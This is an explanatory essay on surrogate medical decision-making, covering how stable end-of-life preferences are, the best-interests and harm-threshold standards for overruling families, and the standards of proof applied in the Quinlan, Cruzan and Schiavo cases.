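In her encyclopedia entry, Jaworska also offers an argument for treating patients who can no longer value anything, despite their earlier refusal. She argues that a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life story, whereas the present patient stands to lose her life. Jaworska thinks the case for treatment is even stronger if the refusal came from a fairly weak preference, such as the patient not wanting to complicate relations with relatives she didn't much care for. Dworkin would presumably say that this underrates how much some people care about how their lives end.

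### How often people change their minds

Margo's disease makes it impossible for her to reconsider her directive. Seriously ill people who keep their capacity can reconsider, and researchers have asked many of them the same questions more than once. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies, 24 of which gave enough data to calculate how often preferences stayed the same. In 17 of those 24, more than 70% of patients kept the same preferences, or more than 70% of individual preferences stayed the same. Hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients generally had more stable preferences than older adults without serious illness. Preferences were also generally more stable among people with more education and people who had engaged in advance care planning (discussing and recording wishes for future care). Refusals of treatment were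 generally more stable than requests for it. The nine studies that examined changes in health showed no consistent relationship between those changes and changes in preferences.

These findings are mixed evidence on whether a directive like Margo's reflects a stable preference. It is a refusal, and refusals were more stable, but many people sign such documents while they are still well, and healthy older adults had less stable preferences.

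*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) is much less reassuring. It reviewed 25 studies published after 2014, with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Part of the disagreement between the two reviews comes from how they measured change. Murali and colleagues counted patients as unstable if they changed their answer even once, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. The studies questioned patients between two and seven times. Among the 15 better-quality studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions, while the length of follow-up made no detectable difference.

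More rounds of questions can make more patients appear to change their minds, even if none do. Suppose that every patient has a fixed view on a yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, because she is tired or misunderstands. After two rounds, 18% of patients would appear to have changed their minds, and after seven rounds, 52% would.

Random error cannot explain all the changes, though, because some followed a pattern. In three of the four studies that tested this, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their wishes. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues appear to have been well placed to detect such an effect in one of the three, *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, because they interviewed 104 people with metastatic cancer after clinic visits about their latest scans. Other studies in the review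 linked changes to hopelessness, distress or a recent stay in the hospital. Age and gender made no difference in any study that examined them. There was also no clear sign that advance care planning made wishes more stable, contrary to what Auriemma and colleagues had found.

People's wishes can also change when their illness is not getting worse. Yale researchers interviewed 189 people aged 60 or over with advanced cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease at least every four months, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. They asked whether the patients would accept very burdensome treatment, or risk physical or cognitive disability, to avoid death. I.M. Matters (2012), a newsletter for internists, reports that nearly half gave inconsistent answers. Changes were more common among people whose health declined, but they also occurred among those whose health was steady, and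 having an advance directive made no difference.

The strongest evidence for stability comes from the Netherlands. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed 4,463 members of a right-to-die association and 1,263 members of a Christian patients' association, all of whom had a directive. Every 18 months, members reported whether they had been through an illness, a bereavement or another major event, and whether it had changed their preferences. In each of four rounds, about 97 to 98% of those who had been through such an event said their preferences were unchanged or stronger. But people who have forgotten their old view will report no change, and the study did not compare one round's preferences with the next. A few may have changed more than they realized, since between 6 and 10% of the right-to-die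 members who had been through such an event altered their documents or wrote new ones in each period. The participants were also unusually committed, as only 7% of the Dutch population had a directive.

Evidence is mixed on whether people's broader goals are more stable than their specific treatment choices. If they are, a surrogate could rely on the goals even when the choices change. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* gives some support to the idea that goals hold steady. In that study, researchers asked 82 frail older people to rate six goals after an acute illness and repeated the questions 12 and 24 weeks later. Most people consistently rated five of the goals as important, including comfort and independence, but only 32 to 43% said the same of extending life. However, it's easy to rate both comfort and independence as important when nobody asks which to give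 up. Murali and colleagues also found that goals changed about as often as treatment preferences.

This weakens the claim that a single recorded answer expresses a settled conviction, and it limits how accurately anyone can predict a patient's next answer. It doesn't refute precedent autonomy, since Dworkin always allowed competent people to change their minds. But Margo might have withdrawn her refusal six months later if she had stayed well enough to reconsider it.

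### Adaptation and mistaken forecasts

A stable refusal can still rest on a mistake. People adapt to illness, and those who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than healthy people predict. But people often have to judge such a life before they have lived it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of seriously ill patients in which most considered incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, and needing care from others to be as bad as death or worse. Some of these patients may have experienced these conditions, but the others could only predict what living with them would be like.

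One explanation of the gap is that the forecast is wrong. *Associations of health literacy, personality traits, and pro-individualism*, a Taiwanese study of people's willingness to complete directives, uses the term "affective forecasting error" for healthy people's failure to predict what they will prefer when ill. Murali and colleagues mention projection bias, the assumption that one's present preferences will persist through changes in health and mood. Someone who imagines using a wheelchair may think of the stairs she couldn't climb and the job she would lose, and forget that on most days she would be thinking about lunch or her grandchildren.

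The other explanation is that people's values change, which can happen without anyone having made a mistake. A climber who loses the use of his legs may come to care more about his friends and less about mountains, and so rate his life as good by standards he didn't hold before. Before the injury, he could have predicted every detail of that life, including how cheerful he would be, and still thought it a poor one.

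Ratings alone don't show which of these explanations is right. If a woman rates her life eight out of ten, she may be using new standards, or she may mean eight out of ten for someone in her condition. Asking what she would give up to be well again would help. If she is cheerful most days but would trade several years of life for her old health, her mood has adjusted without her deciding that health doesn't matter. Dementia makes the problem harder, because the disease may remove the old standards without the person reconsidering them. Firlik wondered whether Margo was happy partly because of her illness.

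Which explanation is right matters a great deal for informed wishes. If the competent Margo were shown a film of one day in her later life, she would see herself painting, jumping around in a novel and being cheerful. She might say that she had expected to be frightened all the time, and tear up the directive. Her refusal would then have been uninformed. Or she might say that this contented woman who can't follow a story is exactly what she hoped never to become. Her refusal would then be informed, since she would have taken her future happiness into account.

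A surrogate cannot show the patient a film of her later life, so he has to look for her reasons in what she wrote and said. Evidence that many people in her condition are content corrects her only if contentment was what she cared about. If she gave no reasons and he assumes that she was afraid of suffering, he may use that evidence to replace her standards with those of people who have adapted, or with his own, while believing that he has only supplied a missing fact.

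Living with an illness can change what a person cares about in ways that no description will, so even the film would leave something out. Dworkin conceded that people are not the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered. He thought this made the case for following an old refusal very weak on the evidentiary view, so he based his own case on integrity. Dresser could accept that Margo had seen the film while competent and signed the refusal anyway, and still want the doctors to treat her pneumonia, because Dresser's argument doesn't depend on the refusal being a mistake.

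## What are a patient's best interests, and when is avoiding harm enough?

Dresser wants doctors to treat Margo's pneumonia for the sake of the life she has now. A surrogate who agrees has to judge what is good for the patient, as John Storar's mother did for a son who had never been able to make medical decisions. *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (Diekema, 2004) quotes two standard definitions of this task. Buchanan and Brock say the surrogate should "promote maximally the good of the individual". The ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress say the surrogate should weigh the patient's interests in each option, subtract the risks and costs, and choose the option with the highest net benefit. Neither definition specifies which interests count or how much weight each should get.

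### What counted for David James

*Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (Hale, 2013) is an English case about David James, a professional musician aged about 68. He went into hospital in May 2012 with a minor problem, caught an infection there and ended up on a ventilator. Over the next seven months he had a stroke, a cardiac arrest and repeated infections, and he lost the capacity to decide about his treatment. He could not sit up, and routine care could hurt him. But he kissed his wife when she leaned over him, smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper, and seemed to enjoy videos on his son's phone.

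The hospital asked a court to declare that, if he got worse, it would be in his best interests for doctors to withhold three treatments: drugs to raise dangerously low blood pressure, a machine to filter his blood, and cardiopulmonary resuscitation. The lawyers agreed on a list of considerations for and against treatment. Those in favor were the value of life itself, the pleasure he still got from his days, the likelihood that he would want treatment until it became hopeless, his family's strong belief that this point had not come, and the view that he should not die amid bitterness and grievance. Those against were the severe damage to his body and brain, the remote chance that he would ever be independent again, and the possibility that the treatments would fail. The treatments would also be extremely hard to endure, and his death might be prolonged and undignified.

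An assessment of a patient's best interests covers survival, suffering, function and relationships, as well as the patient's own probable wishes. If a patient resists treatment, the assessment should also include the burden of forcing it on her. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a treatment that would be good for a young person in theory may not be worth pursuing if staff would have to restrain or sedate her repeatedly.

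### The patient's point of view

Under the American order of standards, a surrogate turns to best interests only when there is too little evidence of the patient's wishes. The surrogate then has to rely mostly on what almost anyone would want, such as relief from pain or a good chance of recovery, so people call the American version objective. American law is more mixed in practice. The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute, tells guardians to consider a person's expressed desires and values and also to act always in that person's best interest. In *The UPC Substituted Judgment/Best Interest Standard for Guardian Decisions*, Frolik and Whitton (2012) argue that this double instruction has failed to promote self-determination.

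English law makes the patient's wishes part of best interests from the start. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone deciding for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests. The Act does not define the term, because, as the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explain, it has to cover such a wide range of decisions. Section 4 instead sets out how to reach a judgment. The decision-maker must:

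- avoid relying merely on the person's age, appearance, condition or behavior;
- consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity;
- help the person take part in the decision, as far as is practicable;
- consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything written with capacity, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's own decision;
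- consult carers and others interested in the person's welfare, where that is practicable and appropriate.

If the treatment is life-sustaining, the decision-maker must also not be motivated by a desire to bring about the person's death. Under Section 4, the decision-maker must consider the person's present wishes as well as her past ones, so Margo's present wishes would carry weight that Dworkin denied them. However, the Act makes it unlawful to give a treatment that the patient refused in a valid and applicable advance decision.

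The courts that heard James's case disagreed about whose point of view to take. The trial judge, Peter Jackson, refused to make the declarations. The Court of Appeal reversed him two weeks later, after James had become much worse. In that court, Sir Alan Ward thought that "recovery" meant a return to health good enough to avert the looming threat of death, and that James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. Lady Justice Arden started from the patient's wishes, but held that a court in doubt about them should assume he would choose as a reasonable person would, and she thought a reasonable person would refuse the treatment.

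The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches. Hale wrote that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". Recovery therefore meant regaining a quality of life that James would think worthwhile, even if he never left the hospital. She also held that the basic question is whether giving a treatment, rather than withholding it, is in the patient's best interests, because treating someone without consent needs a justification. James's wishes still did not automatically prevail, since a competent patient cannot make doctors provide whatever he wants, and a patient's past views might have changed under the strain of illness. She concluded that the Court of Appeal's reasoning was wrong but its result was right, because James's condition had deteriorated so much by the time it sat. He had died on December 31, 2012, ten months before her judgment.

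Taking the patient's point of view is hard. An independent specialist, Dr. Danbury, first reported that even James's current treatment was inappropriate because James would never function as a musician again. Danbury saw James as an individual but focused on his profession and overlooked how much he enjoyed his family. Danbury later withdrew the remark, and the trial judge gave his opinion no additional weight.

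The Supreme Court also did not say how much a patient's wishes should count. *Taking Wishes and Feelings Seriously* discusses an earlier case in which Mr. Justice Munby found no hierarchy among the factors in section 4. *Causes and consequences of delays in treatment-withdrawal from PVS patients*, an article about patients in a permanent vegetative state, reports that judges became more willing to engage with patients' wishes after the James case, but notes that the Act does not require decision-makers to justify acting against those wishes. Some reformers would replace best interests with a person's "will and preferences".

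### Objections, and Kopelman's reply

The oldest complaint about best interests is that the term is too vague. The standard is easy to apply when a safe and simple treatment would save a child's life, but Diekema notes that it is much less clear whether parents violate it by refusing an operation for a cleft lip. International law has the same difficulty. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes best interests a core principle, but Buss (2025), in *How Do We Decide What Is in Children's Best Interests?*, observes that many of the Convention's rights and values conflict with one another.

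Decision-makers can easily fill the gap with their own values. Jehovah's Witness parents may refuse a blood transfusion because they sincerely believe it would deny their child salvation. A court that leaves salvation out has chosen one view of the child's good over another, though it may be right to do so. Diekema thinks that when doctors discuss chemotherapy for leukemia, they often focus on the improved chance of survival and underestimate what the child will go through. The problem also arises with adult patients, because their relatives often reason about welfare too.

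The standard also seems to demand more than any family does for its children. Diekema admits that riding along in the car while he gets his morning coffee is not in his children's best interest, since driving carries some risk, but few people think he should stay at home. Most children would benefit from college, but the law does not make parents pay for it. Parents with several children cannot do what is best for each of them at once.

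The philosopher Loretta Kopelman replies that these critics take "best" too literally. She distinguishes three uses of the standard: a threshold for intervening, an ideal to aim at, and a test of what is reasonable. Parents who apply the test of reasonableness focus on the child and "select wisely from among alternatives", but they may also allow for the needs of the rest of the family. A parent who drives to the coffee shop easily meets this test.

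Diekema objects that this is no longer a best interests standard. He has a point about the wording, but Kopelman answers the charge that the standard demands too much. Her reply is less helpful against the charge that it is vague, because in the disputes that reach court, both sides tend to think they are being reasonable.

### Guiding a choice and overruling one

Much of this dispute comes from using "best interests" both to guide the person who decides and to determine when doctors and judges may overrule that person. Wilkinson and Nair (2015), in *Harm isn't all you need*, separate what parents ought to do from what they may do. Parents can make a worse choice than they should have without making one the state should forbid.

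Salter (2026), in *Between Patient, Parent and Provider*, builds this separation into a framework for pediatrics and offers a case for discussion. Jaylen is a nine-year-old with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. His specialist recommends the drug infliximab, but his devoted parents prefer an elimination diet with no published evidence that it works for Crohn's. The specialist should recommend the drug, and the parents arguably ought to accept it. But Jaylen is not in immediate danger, so there is time to keep talking with his parents and with Jaylen, who says his stomach problems make it hard to play soccer.

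Diekema proposes the harm threshold only for the second job. He starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict someone's liberty to prevent harm to others, and applies it to parents whose decisions endanger their children. Before the state orders treatment over the parents' objections, it should establish that:

1. the refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm;
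2. the harm is imminent, so that someone must act now to prevent it;
3. the refused treatment is necessary to prevent the harm;
4. the treatment has proven efficacy and is therefore likely to prevent it;
5. the treatment does not itself put the child at significant risk of serious harm, and its benefits outweigh its burdens by significantly more than those of the parents' option do;
6. no other option would prevent the harm while being less intrusive and more acceptable to the parents;
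7. the state would intervene in all similar cases;
8. most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

On this view the parents' reasons are irrelevant, because a child who needs blood faces the same danger whether her parents object on religious grounds or fear contamination.

The physician and philosopher Lainie Ross defends a related position called constrained parental autonomy. On her view, parents may compromise one child's best interests for the good of the family, provided they secure every child's basic needs. They may not abuse, neglect or exploit a child, and each child must get what she needs to become an adult who can plan her own life. When parents refuse a proven treatment that is very likely to succeed, Ross thinks the state should step in if the refusal threatens the child's life or carries a high risk of serious illness.

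Lynn Gillam's "zone of parental discretion" is the space that such limits leave to parents. Under her definition, quoted in *How should we decide how to treat the child* (Archard, Cave and Brierley, 2023), doctors tolerate "good enough" decisions unless those decisions would harm the child. The zone lets parents choose a second-best treatment, but it has no equivalent of Diekema's conditions about efficacy and burdens.

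### One refusal at two survival probabilities

Colin Newmark was a young boy in Delaware with Burkitt's lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer. Chemotherapy gave him less than a 40% chance of survival, and without it he would die. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused the treatment. The state's child protection agency tried to authorize it, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the refusal, citing the low chance of success and the dangers of the chemotherapy. Suppose a second child has the same illness, but the same treatment offers a 90% chance of survival.

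The standards can lead to different decisions, as an example with invented numbers shows. If survival scores 100 points, death without treatment scores zero, and the suffering from chemotherapy subtracts 20, then treatment is worth 20 points to Colin (40% of 100, minus 20) and 70 points to the second child. Chemotherapy is the better option for both, so a judge who overrules any choice but the best would order it for both. But Diekema's fifth condition requires treatment to be significantly better than the parents' option. If "significantly" means at least 30 points, a judge applying it would order chemotherapy only for the second child.

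| Rule for overruling the parents | Colin, about 40% | Second child, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests, taken literally | Overrule, unless the burdens outweigh the chance of life | Overrule |
| Diekema's first condition alone | Overrule | Overrule |
| All eight of Diekema's conditions | Probably let the refusal stand | Overrule |
| Ross's test for refusals | Let the refusal stand | Overrule |
| Gillam's zone of parental discretion | Depends on whether losing a 40% chance of life counts as harm, given the burdens | Overrule |

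The second and third rows differ because Colin's parents plainly put him at risk of serious harm by raising his chance of dying from about 60% to 100%. The fifth condition protects their refusal, and applying it requires weighing the benefits of treatment against its burdens, much as in a best interests judgment. If the burden of chemotherapy were 50 points instead of 20, even the literal best interests standard would favor Colin's parents. Diekema accepts that people could disagree with the court's assessment, but thinks the case shows why courts should hesitate when treatment is dangerous or unlikely to work.

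Courts elsewhere have been less hesitant to order treatment. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* compares more than thirty years of cases from England and Wales, where courts apply a best-interests standard, with cases from Germany and the Netherlands, where they apply a harm threshold. Courts authorized treatment intended to save a child's life in 30 of 32 cases, and the German and Dutch courts were willing to order chemotherapy. In one of the two exceptions, an English appeal court let parents refuse a liver transplant, partly because the mother would have had to stay in the country to care for the child while the father worked abroad. The choice of standard seems to have made little difference once a life-saving case reached a judge. It may matter more beforehand, since a doctor who expects to lose might never go to court.

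### Is harm any clearer?

Birchley (2015) argues in *Harm is all you need* that "harm" is just as indeterminate as "best interests". His evidence comes from English family law, where a court must find harm, or a risk of it, before it can remove a child from home. In four similar cases, couples who had been unable to conceive went to clinics in Africa for unconventional fertility treatment and returned to Britain with babies who were not genetically related to the women. The women believed they had given birth to the babies, and all the couples cared for them very well. In one case, the judge found a risk of harm, partly because the boy would grow up with a false belief in his miraculous birth, and permanently removed him from the couple. In two of the other cases, according to press reports, the couples kept the child.

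Birchley also thinks that calling a decision harmful implies an accusation against the parents. English judges tend not to use the word "harm" when parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, apparently because they do not want to call loving parents substandard. Under the best interests standard, a judge can overrule such parents without condemning them, which is an advantage when the doctors and the family have to go on caring for the child together.

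Diekema had anticipated the charge that the harm threshold is subjective. He concedes that people will always have to interpret words like "significant" and "serious", but says his main complaint about best interests is that it is the wrong test for state intervention. Dominic Wilkinson, who also defends the harm threshold, concedes that it may be no less vague than best interests. The case for the threshold therefore depends on whether parents have a claim to make less than the best choices.

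Archard and colleagues doubt that a harm threshold alone gives parents the final say. If parents and doctors agree that neither of two treatments would do significant harm, the threshold does not settle which to use. The parents' choice prevails only if the law also presumes in their favor, and a presumption in favor of the doctors would give the opposite result. Mill's harm principle does not justify a presumption for parents, because he was defending people's control over their own lives, and he criticized fathers who treated their children as part of themselves. Diekema argues that parents usually know their children best and care about them most. Archard and colleagues reply that knowing a child's moods and fears is different from knowing which treatment is best, and that love can distort a parent's judgment.

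These are good reasons for a judge not to assume that the parents are right, but weaker reasons for supervising every family decision, because outsiders make mistakes too and intervention can damage a family. Diekema also argues that parents should be free to raise children by their own values, and that families need some privacy to flourish.

English law still uses the best interests standard. In *Yates v Great Ormond Street Hospital*, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that judges could override parents only to prevent significant harm, and in 2023 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no compelling reason for change. American specialists have moved toward using one standard to guide parents and another to decide when the state should intervene. *Pediatric decision making* (Salter, Hester and colleagues, 2023) presents recommendations from a group of scholars that included Diekema,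 Ross and Kopelman. Under these recommendations, as listed in Rotermund's *SLU Ethicists, Leading Scholars Publish Guidance*, parents should promote their child's health interests while balancing practical limits and other obligations. Clinicians should turn to the state when less restrictive options have failed and the parents' decision leaves the child's basic interests unmet or creates a significant risk of serious harm in the near future.

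The harm threshold is harder to justify for adults who once had capacity. Parents have some claim to pass on their values to a child who has not yet formed any, but the bookkeeper's son has no such claim over his mother, who formed hers long ago. He therefore should not choose what he prefers for her merely because it would do her no serious harm. But her doctors may still need something like a harm threshold to decide when to challenge him, since they know her less well than he does and cannot take every doubtful decision to court.

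## How much proof of a patient's wishes did the courts require?

The disputes about incapacitated adults that reach American courts have mostly been about evidence. Somebody remembers what the patient once said, and the judge has to decide whether that is enough to let her die. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases, the side with the burden only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. For patients who can no longer speak for themselves, many courts chose a standard between these two, called clear and convincing evidence.

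### Karen Quinlan's remarks to her friends

Karen Quinlan stopped breathing for at least two 15-minute periods on the night of April 15, 1975. *In re Quinlan* (1976), decided by the Supreme Court of New Jersey, describes her at 22 as emaciated and unaware of anyone around her, though she blinked and cried out. She depended on a respirator and a feeding tube. Her father asked to have the respirator stopped, and her doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor, the state and her court-appointed representative all opposed the request.

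Karen's mother, her sister and a friend testified that Karen had talked about people dying on machines and had said she would not want that for herself. The trial judge gave these remarks little weight because they were "remote and impersonal", and the higher court agreed. The higher court therefore had no usable evidence of what she wanted, but it ruled unanimously for her father.

The judges reasoned that the patient had a constitutional right to refuse treatment, and that the state's interest in keeping her alive weakened as the treatment became more invasive and her prognosis worsened. They let her guardian and family give their best judgment of whether she would use this right, so that she would not lose it along with her capacity to make decisions. They thought society should accept the family's answer because the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same way. As safeguards,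 they required her doctors to conclude that she had no reasonable chance of regaining awareness, and a hospital ethics committee to agree.

The family therefore never had to prove that Karen herself had refused. The judges relied partly on an assumption about what most people want, and partly on medical forecasts. The experts believed she would probably die soon without the respirator, and none would say she could live more than a year. Her doctors weaned her off the respirator that spring, and she breathed on her own until she died in 1985.

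### Other states, other tests

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dep't of Health* (1990) surveys the state rulings that followed. The rulings differ most when the patient left little or no evidence of their wishes. Joseph Saikewicz, the Massachusetts man who had never had capacity, was 67 and had leukemia. In 1977 the state's highest court approved withholding chemotherapy because it concluded that he would have refused it. Most patients in his position accepted chemotherapy, but the judges reasoned that he would suffer its side effects without understanding why. They had good evidence of how the treatment would feel to him but no evidence of any choice he had made, so their ruling looks more like a judgment about his welfare than about his wishes.

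New York's highest court rejected that approach in 1981. The court thought it unrealistic to ask what John Storar would have wanted, and held that his mother could not stop his transfusions. On the same day, it allowed the removal of Brother Fox's respirator because he had seriously stated his view of such treatment to his community and repeated it shortly before his operation.

In *Conroy* (1985), New Jersey's court tried to make use of evidence that fell short of proof. Claire Conroy was an 84-year-old nursing home resident with severe and irreversible physical and mental decline, and her nephew wanted doctors to remove the feeding tube in her nose. The court set out three tests:

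1. Under the subjective test, a surrogate may stop treatment if there is clear evidence that the patient would have refused it.
2. Under the limited-objective test, there must be some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused, and the pain and suffering of her life must markedly outweigh its satisfactions.
3. Under the pure-objective test, there need be no trustworthy evidence of her wishes, but she must be suffering so much that continued treatment would be inhumane.

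If none of the three tests was met, treatment had to continue. The weaker the evidence of the patient's wishes, the more a surrogate had to show about the patient's suffering. Conroy had died with the tube in place before the ruling, and the judges found the evidence about her inadequate under all three tests. They also admitted that they had been wrong to disregard Quinlan's remarks. They now held that such remarks were evidence, and that their weight depended on how recent, consistent and thoughtful they were, and on how mature the speaker was.

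The same court limited these tests to elderly patients with short life expectancies. In 1987 it considered Nancy Jobes, who was 31 and in a persistent vegetative state. Her remarks were not clear and convincing evidence, but the court let her family decide anyway, as it had in *Quinlan*.

New York decided differently in the case of Mary O'Connor, a 77-year-old woman whom several strokes had left unable to make decisions. She could still respond to simple questions, and doctors thought she might improve somewhat. She had repeatedly said she did not want life support if she could not care for herself. Her daughters opposed a feeding tube but admitted they did not know whether she would have refused food and water in her present state. In 1988 the court ordered the tube. It required proof of a "firm and settled commitment" to ending life support in circumstances like hers. The bookkeeper's son,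 whose only evidence is one remark about machines from twelve years ago, would almost certainly have lost in that court.

### Nancy Cruzan's conversations

Nancy Cruzan was 25 when her car overturned in Missouri in January 1983. Paramedics restarted her heart and breathing, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes, and she entered a persistent vegetative state. She breathed without a machine and received food and water through a tube into her stomach, and medical experts thought she could live for another thirty years. When her parents asked the state hospital to stop the feeding, the staff refused without a court's approval.

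The main witness was Athena Comer, a friend who had shared a house with Nancy Cruzan. About a year before the crash, the two had talked for half an hour about Comer's sister, who had died suddenly and would have been in a vegetative state if she had lived. Comer testified that Cruzan said she would not want to live unless she could be at least halfway normal and do things for herself, and that she hoped her family knew this because such decisions were usually up to the family. Cruzan's sister Christy described two other serious conversations, one after their niece was stillborn and one after their grandmother died. Christy and their mother were certain that Nancy would want the feeding to stop. The lawyer the trial judge appointed to represent Nancy agreed, but he appealed because he thought he had a duty to get a higher court's ruling.

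The trial judge granted the parents' request, but Missouri's Supreme Court reversed him, four to three. It called the statements to Comer unreliable because they were informal reactions to other people's illnesses. It held that nobody could make this choice for Cruzan without a living will or clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling, five to four. The majority assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse artificial food and water, but held that Missouri could demand clear and convincing proof before letting anyone refuse for her. Other states could require less. The majority also noted that Cruzan had talked about not living as a "vegetable" but had not mentioned withdrawing treatment or feeding.

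Missouri then withdrew from the case, and the parents returned to the trial court with more witnesses. Former co-workers recalled Cruzan saying she would not want to live like a vegetable. Her doctor, who had earlier opposed removing the feeding tube, now supported removing it. EBSCO's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* notes that the Missouri courts found the new evidence sufficient. The judge ruled for the parents on December 14, 1990, and Cruzan died on December 26.

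The new remarks were not much more specific than the old ones. More witnesses made it less likely that Comer had misunderstood or misremembered, but because the state had withdrawn, nobody in the courtroom opposed the family. The majority had cited the lack of a real opponent in such hearings as one reason to demand strong proof.

### Which mistake is worse?

The justices disagreed about how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, argued that a mistaken decision to continue treatment leaves things as they are and may yet be put right. Medicine might advance, the law might change, new evidence of the patient's wishes might appear, or she might die despite the treatment. A mistaken withdrawal cannot be corrected, so he concluded that a state may make those who want to stop treatment bear more of the risk of error.

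Justice Brennan replied that wrongly continuing treatment and wrongly ending it are both irrevocable for the patient. If she would have refused treatment, each further year of it prolongs a condition she thought degrading, extends her family's suffering and distorts how people remember her. He dismissed the discovery of new evidence as "more hypothetical than plausible", but new evidence emerged within six months. His stronger objection was that Missouri required clear proof that Cruzan would refuse treatment but no proof that she would want it. He added that if the state worried about one-sided testimony, it could appoint someone to look for more evidence instead of discounting what the family had.

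The amount of proof needed depends on how harmful each of the two mistakes would be, as a short calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse treatment, *W* the harm of withdrawing it from someone who would have wanted it, and *C* the harm of continuing it for someone who would have refused. Let the harm of a correct decision be zero.

- If doctors withdraw treatment, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*.
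- If they continue, they are wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pC*.

Withdrawal has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pC*. Adding *pW* to both sides gives *W* < *p*(*W* + *C*), and therefore

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *C*).

If wrongly withdrawing treatment and wrongly continuing it are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If wrongly withdrawing is three times as bad, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and if it is nine times as bad, 90%. Courts do not attach a percentage to clear and convincing evidence, but New Jersey's court described it as evidence that lets a judge reach a firm conviction "without hesitancy", which suggests a figure well above 50%.

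Rehnquist's argument raises the threshold by lowering *C*. Suppose that *W* is 15 and that *C*, the harm of wrongly continuing treatment for decades, is 10, so the threshold is 60%. If there is a 50% chance that someone will correct the mistake almost at once, the expected harm falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 75%. Brennan's argument lowers the threshold. He thought that treatment gave Cruzan nothing except being "kept metabolically alive". If so, *W* is small and even modest evidence of refusal might be enough.

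The majority said that a state may decline to judge the quality of a patient's life. But a state that sets the threshold at 75% is treating one mistake as three times worse than the other, and that comparison seems to require some view of what the patient's life is like for her. Ideally, *W* and *C* would reflect her own values, since some people dread being kept alive far more than dying too soon. The court is still trying to discover those values, however, so in practice judges or legislators set *W* and *C*.

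The threshold can also change over time. Ten days after the bookkeeper's stroke, a few months of unwanted tube feeding would be a fairly small wrong, while refusing the tube could prevent a recovery. If *W* is nine times *C*, her son should be 90% sure before he refuses. If she is no better after six months, stopping wrongly would do less harm, and continuing unwanted feeding for years would do more. If *W* is then one and a half times *C*, he would need to be only 60% sure.

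Justice Stevens accepted that the important facts needed clear proof, but thought the majority had chosen the wrong facts. He thought the question was what served Cruzan's best interests, which the formula leaves out. Her family, her representative and the trial judge all agreed on what those interests were.

### Terri Schiavo's family against itself

Terri Schiavo's family, unlike Cruzan's, disagreed about what she would have wanted. She suffered a cardiac arrest in Florida in 1990, in her twenties, and never regained consciousness. Quimbee's *Guardianship of Schiavo*, a brief of the case for law students, records that she was in a persistent vegetative state and had no living will or other directive. A tube supplied her food and water. In May 1998 her husband and guardian, Michael, asked a court to authorize its removal, and her parents, Robert and Mary Schindler, opposed him.

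According to the appeal court's opinion, as reproduced by the legal database vLex, either side might have made a suitable surrogate if they had agreed. They did not agree, and Michael stood to inherit from his wife, which looked like a conflict of interest, so he asked the trial court to act as surrogate.

Judge George Greer heard the evidence in January 2000. Michael testified that when his wife Terri's grandmother was in intensive care, Terri had said she would not want to live as a burden, and that she had made similar comments about people on life support on television. His brother Scott recalled her saying, at a funeral lunch for the brothers' grandmother, that she did not want a machine to keep her alive. Scott's sister-in-law Joan said that after a film about a man in a coma, Terri had told her she would want the tubes taken out. Terri's mother and a friend, testifying for the parents,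 said Terri had disapproved of the attempt to take Karen Quinlan off her respirator.

Greer found clear and convincing evidence that she would have refused. He gave the mother's evidence little weight because Terri had been only 11 or 12 at the time. He discounted the friend's account of a later conversation partly because he believed that Quinlan had died in 1976, when in fact she was still alive. This mistake does not show that his overall finding was wrong, since three people had described remarks that supported it. But all three belonged to the husband's family, and the remarks were no more formal than those that Missouri's court had rejected in *Cruzan*. Courts applying the same standard could therefore require very different amounts of proof.

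In *Guardianship of Schiavo* (Altenbernd, 2001), the appeal court called the decision difficult and affirmed it. The parents kept trying to reopen the case, arguing among other things that their daughter was not in a vegetative state and might improve with therapy. The law professor O. Carter Snead considers this dispute secondary to the question of what she had intended.

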